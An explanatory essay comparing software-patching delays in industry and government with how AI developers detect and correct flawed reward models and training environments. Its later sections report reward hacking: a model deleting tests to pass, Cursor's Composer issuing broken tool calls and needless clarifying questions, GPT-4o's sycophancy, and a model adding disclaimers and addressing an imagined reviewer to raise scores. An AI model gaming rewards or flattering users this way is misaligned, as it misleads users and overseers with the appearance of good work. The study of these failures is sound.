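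These numbers are invented, and the comparison changes if an attack could injure people. But a bad patch could injure people too. A crash during an update is a nuisance on an office computer, while on an industrial controller it may leave a furnace uncontrolled. A plant that had waited a day to install CrowdStrike's faulty update would have avoided the failure.

Figures from Dragos, an industrial security company, support patching selectively. Dragos' *Launched* (2026) reports that 3% of the industrial vulnerabilities the company assessed in 2025 needed immediate action, 71% could wait for the next maintenance period or for other protective measures, and 27% never needed fixing. Lee (2026), in *Dragos 2026 OT Cybersecurity Report*, gives the first figure as 2%. Dragos sells help with alternatives to patching, so it has an interest in this conclusion, and outsiders can't easily check how it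 sorted the flaws.

Sometimes the operator has no fix to apply. A quarter of the advisories that Dragos examined offered neither a patch nor another way to reduce the risk. In several investigations, Dragos told a vendor about a flaw under active attack and then waited more than 90 days for the vendor to disclose it, while the attacks continued elsewhere.

The case for waiting is stronger for the controllers that run the process than for the ordinary computers around them. Huff and colleagues estimated that 65.4% of the 1,391 entries in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited could occur in industrial plants, but only two entries were for products they classed specifically as industrial control software. A quarter were for operating systems such as Windows and Linux, and others were for browsers and network equipment. The estimate is rough,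 because an AI model sorted the products into categories and nobody checked which plants had them. The results still suggest that most of the flaws attackers use against plants are in software that offices patch every month.

A plant can also lose control of its process when attackers hit supporting systems rather than controllers. SANS Institute's *Top Takeaways from the Dragos 2026 OT Cybersecurity Report* notes that many of the most disruptive incidents of 2025 hit supporting systems, such as the servers that run operators' software. Operators may be able to patch a spare server first and then switch to it, which they can't do with a turbine.

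### Segmentation and filtering

If a flaw has to stay, the operator can make it harder to reach. Segmentation divides a network into zones and limits the traffic between them. In a factory, for example, a firewall might block every connection to a controller except those from two engineers' computers. An intruder who takes over a computer in the accounts department then can't connect directly to the controller to exploit the flaw.

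The operator can also put a filter in front of the controller, like the one Cloudflare used for React, to check the traffic that the firewall allows. This doesn't change the controller's software, so the controller needs no restart and the operator often needs no approval from the vendor. The filter also needs testing, though, because one that is too strict could block a genuine command.

Both measures reduce the daily risk while the flaw remains, but neither corrects it. If segmentation stops 90% of attacks, an unpatched device faces about the same risk in a year with segmentation as in five weeks without it. This estimate does not hold if attackers can bypass the firewall.

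Many plants give attackers a way into their industrial networks. Dragos found poor separation between office and industrial networks in 81% of its assessments, although the companies that hire it may not be typical. In 73% of the break-ins it has investigated, attackers got in through remote-access systems, which are meant to let people cross between the two networks. According to Lee, 73% of vulnerable industrial equipment is deep inside control networks, where segmentation can protect it, and 22% is at the border with the office network. The equipment at the border needs patches quickly because the machines behind it depend on it for protection.

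Operators also need to know what to block, and vendors rarely tell them. Huff and colleagues found specific, usable alternatives to patching for only 13.4% of the entries in the government catalogue. Another 5% had advice too general to apply, and the rest had none. The researchers then studied how the attacks worked and wrote 252 protective measures for 198 vulnerabilities. Segmentation was the most common, and they rated it highly because nearly three-quarters of the relevant flaws can be exploited without any action by plant staff. They rated user training poorly for the same reason. The researchers based these ratings on their own judgement and propose laboratory tests as the next step.

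### Update duties in law

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires security updates for most products that contain software and connect to a device or network. It entered into force on 10 December 2024, but its main requirements apply only from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period of at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Products that people normally use for longer should get longer support. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years after its release, or until the support period ends if that is later.

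Manufacturers must turn on automatic security updates by default where they suit the product, and give users an easy way to postpone them or opt out. The Act's introductory text excludes from this requirement products for industrial settings where an automatic update could interfere with operations, which is consistent with much of the operators' argument. Manufacturers must also separate security fixes from new features where technically possible, which addresses a common complaint about forced updates.

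The Act's reporting duty has applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. This duty covers products already on the market, but the update duties mostly don't, unless the manufacturer substantially changes the product after December 2027. A camera sold in 2026 with no update channel can therefore stay in use legally for as long as it works. The Act also can't make a bankrupt company write patches, though it requires a manufacturer that is closing down to warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its customers.

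Medical devices fall outside the Act because they have their own EU rules. In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied since 29 March 2023 to new applications for medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. The manufacturer must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) how it will find and fix vulnerabilities after sale. It must provide patches on a reasonable regular schedule, and as soon as possible for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks. It must list the device's software components so a hospital can check whether a flaw in a third-party library affects its equipment. On 1 October 2023, the FDA began refusing applications that lacked this information.

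The FDA says it usually doesn't need to review a change made only to improve security, but manufacturers sometimes tell hospitals that they can't patch a device without new approval. Hospitals still have many devices that the FDA cleared before 2023. Section 524B doesn't apply to those unless the manufacturer changes one enough to need a new application.

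## Whether fixes now arrive before attacks

A hospital that takes six months to patch a device runs little risk if attackers need a year to exploit the flaw, but attackers have become faster. By the best-known measure, attacks on exploited flaws now begin, on average, a week before a patch exists.

That measure is Google-owned Mandiant's time-to-exploit, the number of days between a patch's release and the first known exploitation. It is negative when exploitation comes first. Kutscher (2026) reports an estimated mean of −7 days for 2025 in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026*. The earlier values in the table come from Help Net Security and Duo's *Attackers Are Getting Faster at Exploiting Flaws*.

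| Period | Mean time-to-exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 63 days |
| 2020–early 2021 | 44 days |
| 2021–2022 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) |

The mean time-to-exploit covers only vulnerabilities that attackers exploited, so it leaves out many flaws, even well-known ones. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports no known exploitation for 58% of the 2023 flaws that got media coverage and 72% of the 2023 flaws that had a published exploit or demonstration.

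The mean also includes zero-days, which made up 97 of the 138 exploited flaws that Mandiant analysed for 2023. Installing patches faster can't stop the first attacks on zero-days.

### How a few early attacks make the mean negative

Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws in a year, and four of them are zero-days. The table uses invented numbers to show when each attack began and whether a machine that installs every patch on day 7 or day 43 would have had the patch in time.

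| Flaw | First attack, in days after the patch | Patched in time on day 7? | Patched in time on day 43? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −150 | No | No |
| B | −60 | No | No |
| C | −15 | No | No |
| D | −5 | No | No |
| E | 2 | No | No |
| F | 10 | Yes | No |
| G | 18 | Yes | No |
| H | 25 | Yes | No |
| I | 40 | Yes | No |
| J | 65 | Yes | Yes |

The ten values add up to −70, so the mean is −7 days, the same as Mandiant's estimate for 2025. Yet the machine that updates within a week is patched before attacks begin for five of the six n-days, compared with one for the machine that takes 43 days. Without flaw A, the mean would be +9 days. A year with only the six n-days would have a mean of 27 days and look far safer, even though attackers were no slower to use published patches.

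A few extreme cases also move the real figure. Duo reports that seven of the 246 flaws in the 2021–2022 sample still had no patch, and that Mandiant stopped counting their time-to-exploit at the end of the year. Without that limit, the mean would have been 20 days instead of 32. To move the mean by 12 days, each of the seven must account for roughly another 420 days.

Better investigation also lowers the mean time-to-exploit. If investigators discover that an attack began three months earlier than they thought, time-to-exploit for that flaw falls by three months, even though the attackers did nothing differently. Many first-exploitation dates never become public, and others are known only to the month or quarter.

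### Attacks on patched flaws

Zero-days are only part of the explanation, because attackers have also become quicker at exploiting flaws that already have patches (n-days). Of the 93 n-days in the 2021–2022 sample, attackers first exploited 29 (31%) within a month of disclosure and 23 (25%) only after six months. For the 41 n-days of 2023, CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* (2024) reports that 12% were exploited within a day, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. Only two went unexploited for more than six months.

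This speed-up isn't visible in the earlier data. Mandiant thought that n-day exploitation might have slowed slightly between 2020 and 2022, while the overall mean fell from 44 days to 32. It attributed the lower mean to the high proportion of zero-days, but that proportion had risen only from 61% to 62%. The mean could have fallen because zero-day attacks began longer before the patch, but this can't be checked from Mandiant's published averages, which combine both kinds of flaw.

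By a rough estimate from the 2023 figures, only 41 of the 138 flaws (30%) would have been patched before the first known attack even if every machine had installed every patch as soon as it came out. Installing within a day would have been soon enough for 26%, within a week for 21%, and within a month for 13%. An organisation therefore gains more by cutting its delay from a month to a week than from a week to a day.

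That ceiling applies only to the first attack, and most victims of a flaw are attacked later. In 2025, several groups exploited a flaw in SAP NetWeaver, a platform for business software, before SAP patched it in April. Several suspected Chinese espionage groups began using it afterwards, and customers who had installed the patch promptly would have been safe from their attacks through this flaw. Vendors often patch zero-days quickly. Of the 153 in the 2021–2022 sample, they patched 101 within a week of the first known exploitation, though 23% took more than a month. The number of companies hit before the patch, whether three or 3,000, doesn't affect a zero-day's time-to-exploit.

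### Fewer flaws fully fixed

Organisations that manage their own patching often take more than a month to fix even flaws that attackers are known to use. Verizon's 2026 annual report on data breaches draws on patching records from more than 13,000 organisations. In 2025 these organisations fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue of known exploited flaws, down from 38% the year before, according to CISA officials quoted in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. The median time to fully fix one of these flaws rose from 32 days to 43.

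Organisations may have slowed down or had too much to fix. Abbasi argues for the latter in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, using more than a billion records that the security company Qualys supplied to Verizon. Qualys counts instances, so one flaw on 100 machines is 100 instances. Instances linked to CISA's catalogue rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million over four years, and by 78% in the last year.

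In 2025, 35% of instances of a flaw were still open four weeks after CISA listed it, up from 27% in 2024. Organisations closed about 343 million instances within four weeks in 2025, 59% more than the roughly 216 million in 2024, but the total number of instances grew faster. In 2025 they also closed 63.7 million instances before CISA had listed the flaws. This was 30% more than the year before, but a smaller share of the total, 12.1% compared with 16.6%.

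These figures favour the explanation that organisations were overwhelmed, but there are reasons for caution. Qualys sells automation for this kind of work, and Abbasi concludes that companies need more of it. The totals also grow when Qualys gains customers or its customers scan more machines, and Abbasi doesn't give the number of instances per organisation. If the customer base grew as fast as the load, each organisation did about as much work as before and still fell behind. The decline also covers only one year, after two years of improvement that made 2024 the best on record.

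Abbasi reports a median of 9 days from detecting an instance to closing it, unchanged from earlier years. This is compatible with Verizon's 43 days if Verizon counts a flaw as fixed only when an organisation has repaired the last copy. Suppose a company has the flaw on 19 machines, and the time to patch each one follows an exponential curve with a half-life of 9 days. The chance that all 19 have the patch after t days is

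(1 − 2^(−t/9))¹⁹

which reaches one half at about 43 days. The 9-day figure describes how fast the staff work on a typical machine. An intruder needs only one that they haven't reached, so the longer figure is a better guide to the company's risk.

### Why organisations delay

The most detailed study of individual delays found mostly organisational reasons for them. In *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management*, Dissanayake, Zahedi and colleagues (2022) followed an Australian state health agency and the American company it paid to patch the operating systems of 1,500 servers. They read minutes of patching meetings from October 2016 to May 2021 and sat in on 66 of them. The agency allowed two days to learn of a new patch, a week to assess it, and four weeks in all to have it installed.

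Of the 232 tasks that the two organisations had closed, 132 overran the agency's limits and 57 met them. The researchers excluded the other 43 for reasons such as a missing end date. They recorded 417 causes for the 132 delays, or about three each. Poor coordination was the most common cause (24.9%), followed by waiting for information or other input (16.8%). Of the delayed tasks, 54% were in deployment, when staff install the patch and restart the server.

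The minutes show how ordinary these delays were. Engineers asked to move one server's patching slot because it clashed with a nightly backup, and five weeks later the business side hadn't replied. A ban on changes between 15 November and 3 December pushed one hospital's patches outside the normal schedule, and staff were spending 15 to 20 hours a month rearranging such dates. Replacing an outdated browser on some old servers should have taken a week but took 11 months, including the time spent getting a price quotation approved.

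Technical problems made coordination harder. Some patches wouldn't work with old software that ran critical medical services, so the agency had to replace the software, buy extended support or accept the risk. Other patches were faulty, and engineers could spend days looking for the cause on their own servers before they suspected the vendor's patch. Delayed testing tasks ran an average of 3.6 months late.

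The study covers a single outsourcing arrangement, and troublesome tasks are more likely than others to come up at meetings. The percentages show how often a cause appeared, which may differ from how many days of delay it caused. Still, releasing the vendor's patch a week earlier would have shortened few of these delays. Automatic installation would have removed some of the scheduling, but the hospitals would still have had to agree to restarts.

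Other organisations delay because patching isn't a priority. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Murphy and Stone argue that delaying can seem rational. Skilled attackers have been scarce compared with vulnerable companies, so a small firm could reasonably expect to be left alone, and much of the cost of a breach falls on its customers. They expect AI to weaken this reasoning by making attacks cheaper. Mandiant's investigators saw attackers adopting AI tools in 2025 but still traced most successful intrusions to human and organisational failures.

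### A three-day deadline

If organisations can't patch everything quickly, they can at least choose what to patch first. On 10 June 2026 CISA ordered US civilian federal agencies to do this in a directive called BOD 26-04. The previous system gave every vulnerability in the catalogue of known exploited flaws the same kind of deadline, as Tenable explains, and SecurityWeek notes that it didn't penalise agencies for missing one. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) instead bases the deadline on four questions:

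- Can people reach the vulnerable machine from the public internet?
- Is the flaw in the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities?
- Could an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would a successful attack give partial or total control of the machine?

For each catalogued vulnerability, an agency has to work out only whether the flaw is exposed to the internet, because CISA publishes the answers to the other three questions. The agency has three days to fix a flaw that is in the catalogue and exposed to the internet if an attacker can automate the attack and gain total control. It must also check whether someone broke in before the patch. Agencies have longer when the combination of answers is less dangerous, and they can leave some flaws until the next system upgrade.

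CISA tried the scheme on the vulnerabilities of one large agency. About 1% fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for an upgrade, according to CyberScoop. If other agencies are similar, the three-day deadline would apply to few enough vulnerabilities to be practical. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them yet. The law firm Wiley, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the timelines "bordering on unrealistic". The Australian health agency allowed two days just for learning that a patch existed, so an agency with similar procedures would have to bypass most of them to meet a three-day deadline.

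CISA (2026) justifies the urgency partly by saying that AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and attacks on the flaw it fixes. But a flaw that meets all four conditions is in the catalogue because attackers have already used it, so the three-day deadline can't prevent the first attack. It limits how many agencies later attacks reach, and the check for earlier break-ins is meant to catch intruders who got in before the patch. Wiley points out that the guidance doesn't address flaws that attackers are using but CISA hasn't listed, or those without a patch.

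Nobody can yet judge the results. According to FedRAMP (2026), the government programme that certifies cloud services, agencies had until 7 August to update their policies, and the deadlines apply from 7 December. FedRAMP has moved the start of its own matching rules from June 2027 to 7 December. A certified cloud provider may block access to a flaw, for instance by taking the service off the public internet, and repair it later.

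### Two readings of the record

One reading of this evidence is that automatic updating works, and the problem is that some vendors and owners don't use it. Even in 2009, silent updates reached nearly all active Chrome users within three weeks, well before attackers start exploiting many n-days. The slow patching times in Verizon's report come from organisations that mostly schedule patches themselves. The three flaws that Mandiant's investigators saw most often in 2025 were in SAP NetWeaver, Oracle E-Business Suite and SharePoint Server, products that large organisations run on their own servers.

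On the other reading, faster updates have mainly pushed attackers from old browser flaws to zero-days, or to equipment that updates slowly and that nobody watches. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of them, a record low, and business products for 48%, a record high. About half of those business products were security or networking equipment. Fourteen of the zero-days affected edge devices, such as routers and other machines where an organisation's network meets the internet. The true number for edge devices is probably higher, because most of them can't run the software that detects intruders.

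The zero-day counts are weaker evidence for both readings than they seem. A fall in browser zero-days can't be a direct effect of installing patches faster. Charrier and colleagues think that browser makers' other defences, such as those that contain the damage from a flaw, are working, and that attackers may also have become better at hiding. Quick updates could help indirectly by making a newly discovered exploit useful for less time, but the counts don't isolate that effect.

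Attackers still target products that update themselves. Operating systems for computers and phones had 39 zero-days in 2025, more than any other category and up from 31 in 2024, while business products' share of all zero-days rose only from 46% to 48%. The total number of zero-days has stayed between 60 and 100 a year for about five years. It was higher in 2023, when the mean time-to-exploit was 5 days, than in 2025, when the mean was −7 days, so a surge in zero-days can't explain the latest fall in the mean.

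The first reading is better supported for n-days, because a machine that updates itself within days avoids many attacks that still succeed against one that takes six weeks. The second is right that a large share of attacks come too early for any update to stop them. It remains unproven that updates caused attackers to move to business servers and edge devices. These hold valuable data or lead to it, so attackers might have turned to them anyway.

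To find out, researchers would need records of individual break-ins, including those at organisations that never hire Mandiant. Each record would need to show which product the attacker exploited, whether a patch existed that day, whether the victim had installed it, and which group was responsible. Researchers would also need the number of machines running each product, to tell whether a product is more dangerous or just more popular.

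The most useful comparison would be between a product that switches to automatic updates and a similar one that doesn't. If updates simply protect people, n-day break-ins per million machines should fall for the first product and stay level for the second. If attackers move to the second product, break-ins there should rise, particularly by groups that used to attack the first. A rise in zero-day attacks on the first product would suggest instead that attackers had changed their methods. Investigators would have to watch both products equally closely, which is hardest on edge devices, where attackers would be expected to go if they moved.

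## How developers revise reward models and training environments, and how often

An AI developer keeps its reward models and training environments on its own computers, so, like a cloud provider, it can correct them without waiting for customers to install anything. Corrections are delayed because the developer must first notice that a score no longer matches what people want, and then produce a better one. Training usually continues in the meantime, and every training step can make the system better at exploiting the flaw.

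### The revision loop

Suppose a developer is training an assistant to answer medical questions, and the reward model scores long answers too highly. The developer can correct this in a loop:

1. Train the assistant against the current reward model for a while.
2. Sample answers from the newly trained assistant.
3. Ask people to judge some of those answers, and look for cases where their judgement and the score disagree. Here, people dislike the longest answers, which score best.
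4. Collect new comparisons of long and short answers, and retrain the reward model on them.
5. Resume training against the new reward model, from either the current assistant or an earlier version.

Even a good reward model needs this loop, because training changes the answers it has to score. The reward model learned from comparisons of answers the assistant used to give. After enough training, the assistant gives answers unlike any of those, and the scores become unreliable.

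If the fault is in a training environment, the developer edits code at step 4. Suppose a programming task counts as solved when the test program reports no failures, and the system starts deleting the tests. An engineer might take an afternoon to make the grader restore the original tests before it runs, test the change on saved examples of the cheat, and confirm that these no longer pass.

If a reward model favours long answers, that bias is spread across millions of numbers, so the developer can't remove it by editing a line of code. The developer has to supply enough counterexamples to shift the bias, then measure whether they worked. The new comparisons can also introduce a new bias.

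One of Meta's chat models often replied in English to people writing in Hindi. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reward model also favoured English replies to Hindi messages. Meta collected extra comparisons to correct the reward model and trained the chat model on new examples based on real failures. The failure rate on a difficult test set fell from 75% to 1.5%. The paper doesn't report how long the repair took.

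### Published schedules

In 2022, Anthropic researchers updated their reward models and their assistant about once a week with new human feedback (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). In 2023, Meta collected labels in batches for the chat versions of Llama 2 and retrained its reward models as the batches came in. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes repeatedly revising reward models and preference data as normal practice in commercial systems.

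Meta's more recent chat model, which people use to talk to AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, has an unusually detailed public record. Meta built 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, and the eight that followed the public launch came out about once a month. Nie and colleagues name four of the reward models by the date of each model's latest batch of labels: 23 September, 18 October, 18 November and 29 December 2024. These dates are 25, 31 and 41 days apart.

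They also tested each reward model on the next batch of comparisons. The table shows how often the old model picked the answer that people preferred, and how often its replacement did after training on that batch. "Saved chats" are conversations that annotators read afterwards, and "live chats" are ones they took part in.

| New batch | Saved chats, old model | Saved chats, retrained model | Live chats, old model | Live chats, retrained model |
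|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 October | 57.2% | 72.1% | 50.3% | 64.4% |
| 18 November | 55.7% | 72.5% | 51.0% | 62.8% |
| 29 December | 61.9% | 74.2% | 54.6% | 66.9% |

Within about a month, the old reward models did little better on live chats than a coin toss, which would score 50%. The comparison favors the retrained models because they had trained on the batch used in it. The product was also changing, so the assistant's drift may explain only part of the drop in accuracy.

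Meta relied too heavily on a reward model when training its twelfth version. The reward model trained on public conversations rated this version above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions, but another trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In a seven-day test on real users, engagement depth fell by 2.9%. The new version also used far more emojis. Meta adjusted its instructions to annotators and its mix of training data, and began treating any win rate above 65% as a warning. Engagement rose again with the next three versions.

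New versions come out about once a month, so a correction that waits for the next one takes weeks. Nie and colleagues say that problems like this usually disappear "within a few subsequent iterations", which could mean several months. They judge success mainly by engagement, which is also a proxy. The loop brought the reward model back into line with engagement, but it couldn't show whether more engagement was good for the people chatting.

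*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) notes that more frequent revision brings more benefit but requires training more new models. It proposes updating the existing reward model and assistant slightly as each set of labels arrives, instead of retraining both from scratch.

Developers revise training tasks as well. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes an agent that operates a computer through its screen and keyboard. Between training runs, its developers have the current agent try each task eight times, then keep only the tasks it solves one to seven times. This removes tasks that are too easy or too hard to learn from. It doesn't detect faulty graders, because a task on which the agent can cheat half the time would usually be kept.

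### How much training a flawed reward can bear

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far training against a fixed reward model can go before it does harm. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then trained a language model against each smaller reward model and treated the large model's score as the true reward. They found what they call over-optimisation, in which the true reward rose at first and later fell, even as the smaller model's score kept rising.

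They measured the amount of training by how far the language model had moved from its starting point. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities that two models give to the same answers. For each answer the trained model produces, take the logarithm of its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the starting model, and average the results. Two identical models have a KL divergence of zero. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward after reinforcement learning closely follows

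R(d) = d(a − b ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the experiment, and this b is unrelated to the patching rate used earlier. A larger b means the flaws take over sooner. The formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

The reward peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level of zero at d = exp(a/b). With a = 1 and b = 0.3, it peaks near d = 10 and returns to zero near d = 28, beyond which the model is worse than before training began.

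Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so its square root, d, grows roughly in proportion to the steps. The table compares a slow training run, in which d increases by one unit a day, with a fast one, in which it increases by seven. Both speeds are invented.

| Distance d | True reward | Slow run gets there after | Fast run gets there after |
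|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.6 | 5 days | 0.7 days |
| 10 | 3.1 | 10 days | 1.4 days |
| 20 | 2.0 | 20 days | 2.9 days |
| 28 | 0.0 | 28 days | 4 days |
| 40 | −4.3 | 40 days | 5.7 days |

If both developers replace their reward models once a week, the slow run reaches d = 7 before the replacement, where the true reward is 2.9 and still rising. The fast run reaches d = 49, where the true reward is −8.2. The fast developer would have to replace the reward model every day to do as well as the slow one does with weekly replacement. Estimating the damage from a delay therefore requires multiplying the delay by the speed of training, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

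A better reward model also allows a longer delay. Gao and colleagues found that b falls steadily as the reward model gets larger. If b were 0.2 instead of 0.3, the peak would move from d = 10 to d = 55, and the fast run would take nearly eight days to reach it instead of a day and a half.

The same formula fits methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). In those experiments, the AI model GPT-4 judged the answers.

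The formula is less certain for current systems. Gao and colleagues warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward actively and that the pattern may break down with stronger ones. Their method also can't detect cases where the labels fail to reflect what people want. Flaws in a grader's code may take hold abruptly, and Gao and colleagues cite work by Alexander Pan and others that found abrupt changes in some environments. For example, if a faulty test program gives full marks when a test is deleted, a system gains nothing from the flaw until it happens to delete one. Training can then quickly make such deletions more common.

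### What repeated revision gains

Gao and colleagues extended their formula to training that uses several reward models in turn. If k reward models each cover an equal share of the total distance d, the final true reward is

R = d(a − b ln d + b ln k)

With the same constants and a total distance of 28, the assistant gains about zero with a single reward model, 5.8 with two, 11.7 with four and 17.5 with eight. Each doubling adds about 5.8, so going from one reward model to two gains as much as going from four to eight.

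The extension assumes that each new reward model is exactly as good as the first was when new, and that distances add up. It must also stop working at some value of k, since the formula doesn't hold over very short distances. Developers can't easily predict how much a given batch of labels will help. Gao and colleagues found that a reward model barely beat chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons and improved with more, but they found no clear formula for the effect of the amount of data, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out.

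Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated revision directly in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They also used a large reward model in place of people. In each of four rounds, the current language model answered 1,000 instructions, and the large reward model chose between the answers in each pair. The researchers trained a new, small reward model on those choices, then trained the language model against it for 6,000 steps. They repeated most of the experiments with eight random starting conditions.

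After one round, the true reward collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200, and fell below zero. After four rounds, the true reward stayed positive even at high divergence for the methods that restarted the language model each round. Training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far gave the best results, ahead of using only the latest batch or a sample from every batch. Averaging the old and new reward models was no better than using the newest one, though larger reward models benefited more from being combined. For most methods, the gains shrank after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

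Results depended heavily on which version of the language model each round started from. The safest choice was to discard the trained model after each round and start again from the original. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest version, it over-optimised again in the second round, and its average true reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth, although the reward models were new. They attribute this to long training, which narrowed the range of answers the model gave and left fewer alternatives for the new reward to reinforce. Starting each round partway between the previous starting point and the latest version improved results on average but didn't fix the worst cases.

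The language model in these experiments was small, with 410 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the largest current models. Even so, some developers follow the safer approach. Meta's chat model starts from the same Llama model each time, and *Qwen-CUA* restarts from a fixed checkpoint (a saved version of the model) so that mistakes from one run don't carry over into the next. Restarting takes more computation because each run repeats earlier training.

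### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 company post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on the reactions of real users. Cursor can ship a new checkpoint as often as every five hours.

Each cycle begins with billions of tokens (fragments of words or code) from conversations with the current checkpoint. Cursor's software turns users' reactions into rewards, which the training system uses to adjust the model. The company then runs tests and releases the new checkpoint if it finds no significant loss of quality. In comparisons on real users, code from Composer 1.5 stayed in their projects 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

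Because the cycle is short, nearly all the training data comes from the version that Cursor is adjusting. According to Jackson and colleagues, older data would increase the risk of over-optimisation. Meta has some evidence that recent data is valuable. Depth of engagement was 10.6% higher when it trained on messages sent to its latest model than when it trained on messages sent to earlier versions.

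Cursor found at least two reward hacks. One involved tool calls, the commands that Composer issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor discarded training examples with broken commands, so Composer received a negative reward for failing a difficult task but none for issuing a broken command. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns −1, and Composer succeeds at a certain kind of task 30% of the time. An honest attempt then earns −0.4 on average, which is worse than the zero for a broken command. Training discouraged failed attempts but not broken commands, so Composer began issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken commands as failures. In the example, a broken command would then earn −1, making an honest attempt the better choice.

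In the other hack, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the code edits it made, and it lost nothing for code it hadn't written. This hack was harder to spot because a good assistant does ask questions when a request is ambiguous. But the reward never discouraged asking another question, so the share of replies containing edits would have kept falling. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function until the rate stabilised, though it doesn't describe the change.

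Jackson and colleagues argue that hacks are easier to catch with real users than in simulations, where nobody complains when a model cheats. With real users, they say, each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report". This is plausible for broken commands, which users can see failing, but less convincing for the needless questions, which went to real users even though the reward didn't reflect a problem. Cursor caught that hack by watching a separate statistic, the rate of edits.

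Cursor, the only source for this account, doesn't say when either hack began, when anyone noticed it or how long the repair took. The five-hour figure measures how quickly Cursor can update the model after correcting a reward, and excludes the time needed to find the fault. The same speed also helps a hack spread, because up to 33 new checkpoints can reinforce it if nobody notices it for a week.

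Cursor also trains Composer in simulated environments. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied some of the infrastructure, says each training step takes five to fifteen minutes. That allows 96 to 288 steps a day. If Cursor revised the reward weekly, as Anthropic did in 2022, the reward would stay the same for roughly 700 to 2,000 steps.

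Feedback may also slow down. Composer's users now respond within about an hour of a suggested edit, but Cursor expects future agents to work alone for several hours at a time. Users will then judge finished work, which should give a clearer signal, but faults will take longer to appear in the data.

### OpenAI withdraws a GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this to several changes that had each looked useful on its own. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had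 limited sycophancy.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI's staff were sure something was wrong. Late that night they reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, and detecting the problem took most of that time.

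The correction time is longer if measured from the first sign of trouble. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company released it anyway because its automated tests looked good and users in a small trial liked it. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy.

A user trial couldn't answer the question, because users' approval was also part of the faulty reward. Meta's trial did reveal a problem with its twelfth version, because users engaged less with it. But if sycophancy makes people like a model more, a trial that measures how much they like it will favour the sycophantic version.

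OpenAI still had the earlier model, so it was able to protect its users before it had corrected the training process. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, listed changes to training methods among the further steps the company was taking. At the time of its second statement, on 2 May, OpenAI was still adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. Neither statement gives a date for correcting the reward.

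### Anthropic rolls back and pauses training

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three interruptions to the company's training in 2026. In February, while training Mythos Preview, staff noticed the model addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that never mentioned one. It had picked up the habit in environments whose instructions referred to a reviewer. The model also added many disclaimers to its answers to raise its score on a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared, losing three days of training, and fixed the environments before resuming.

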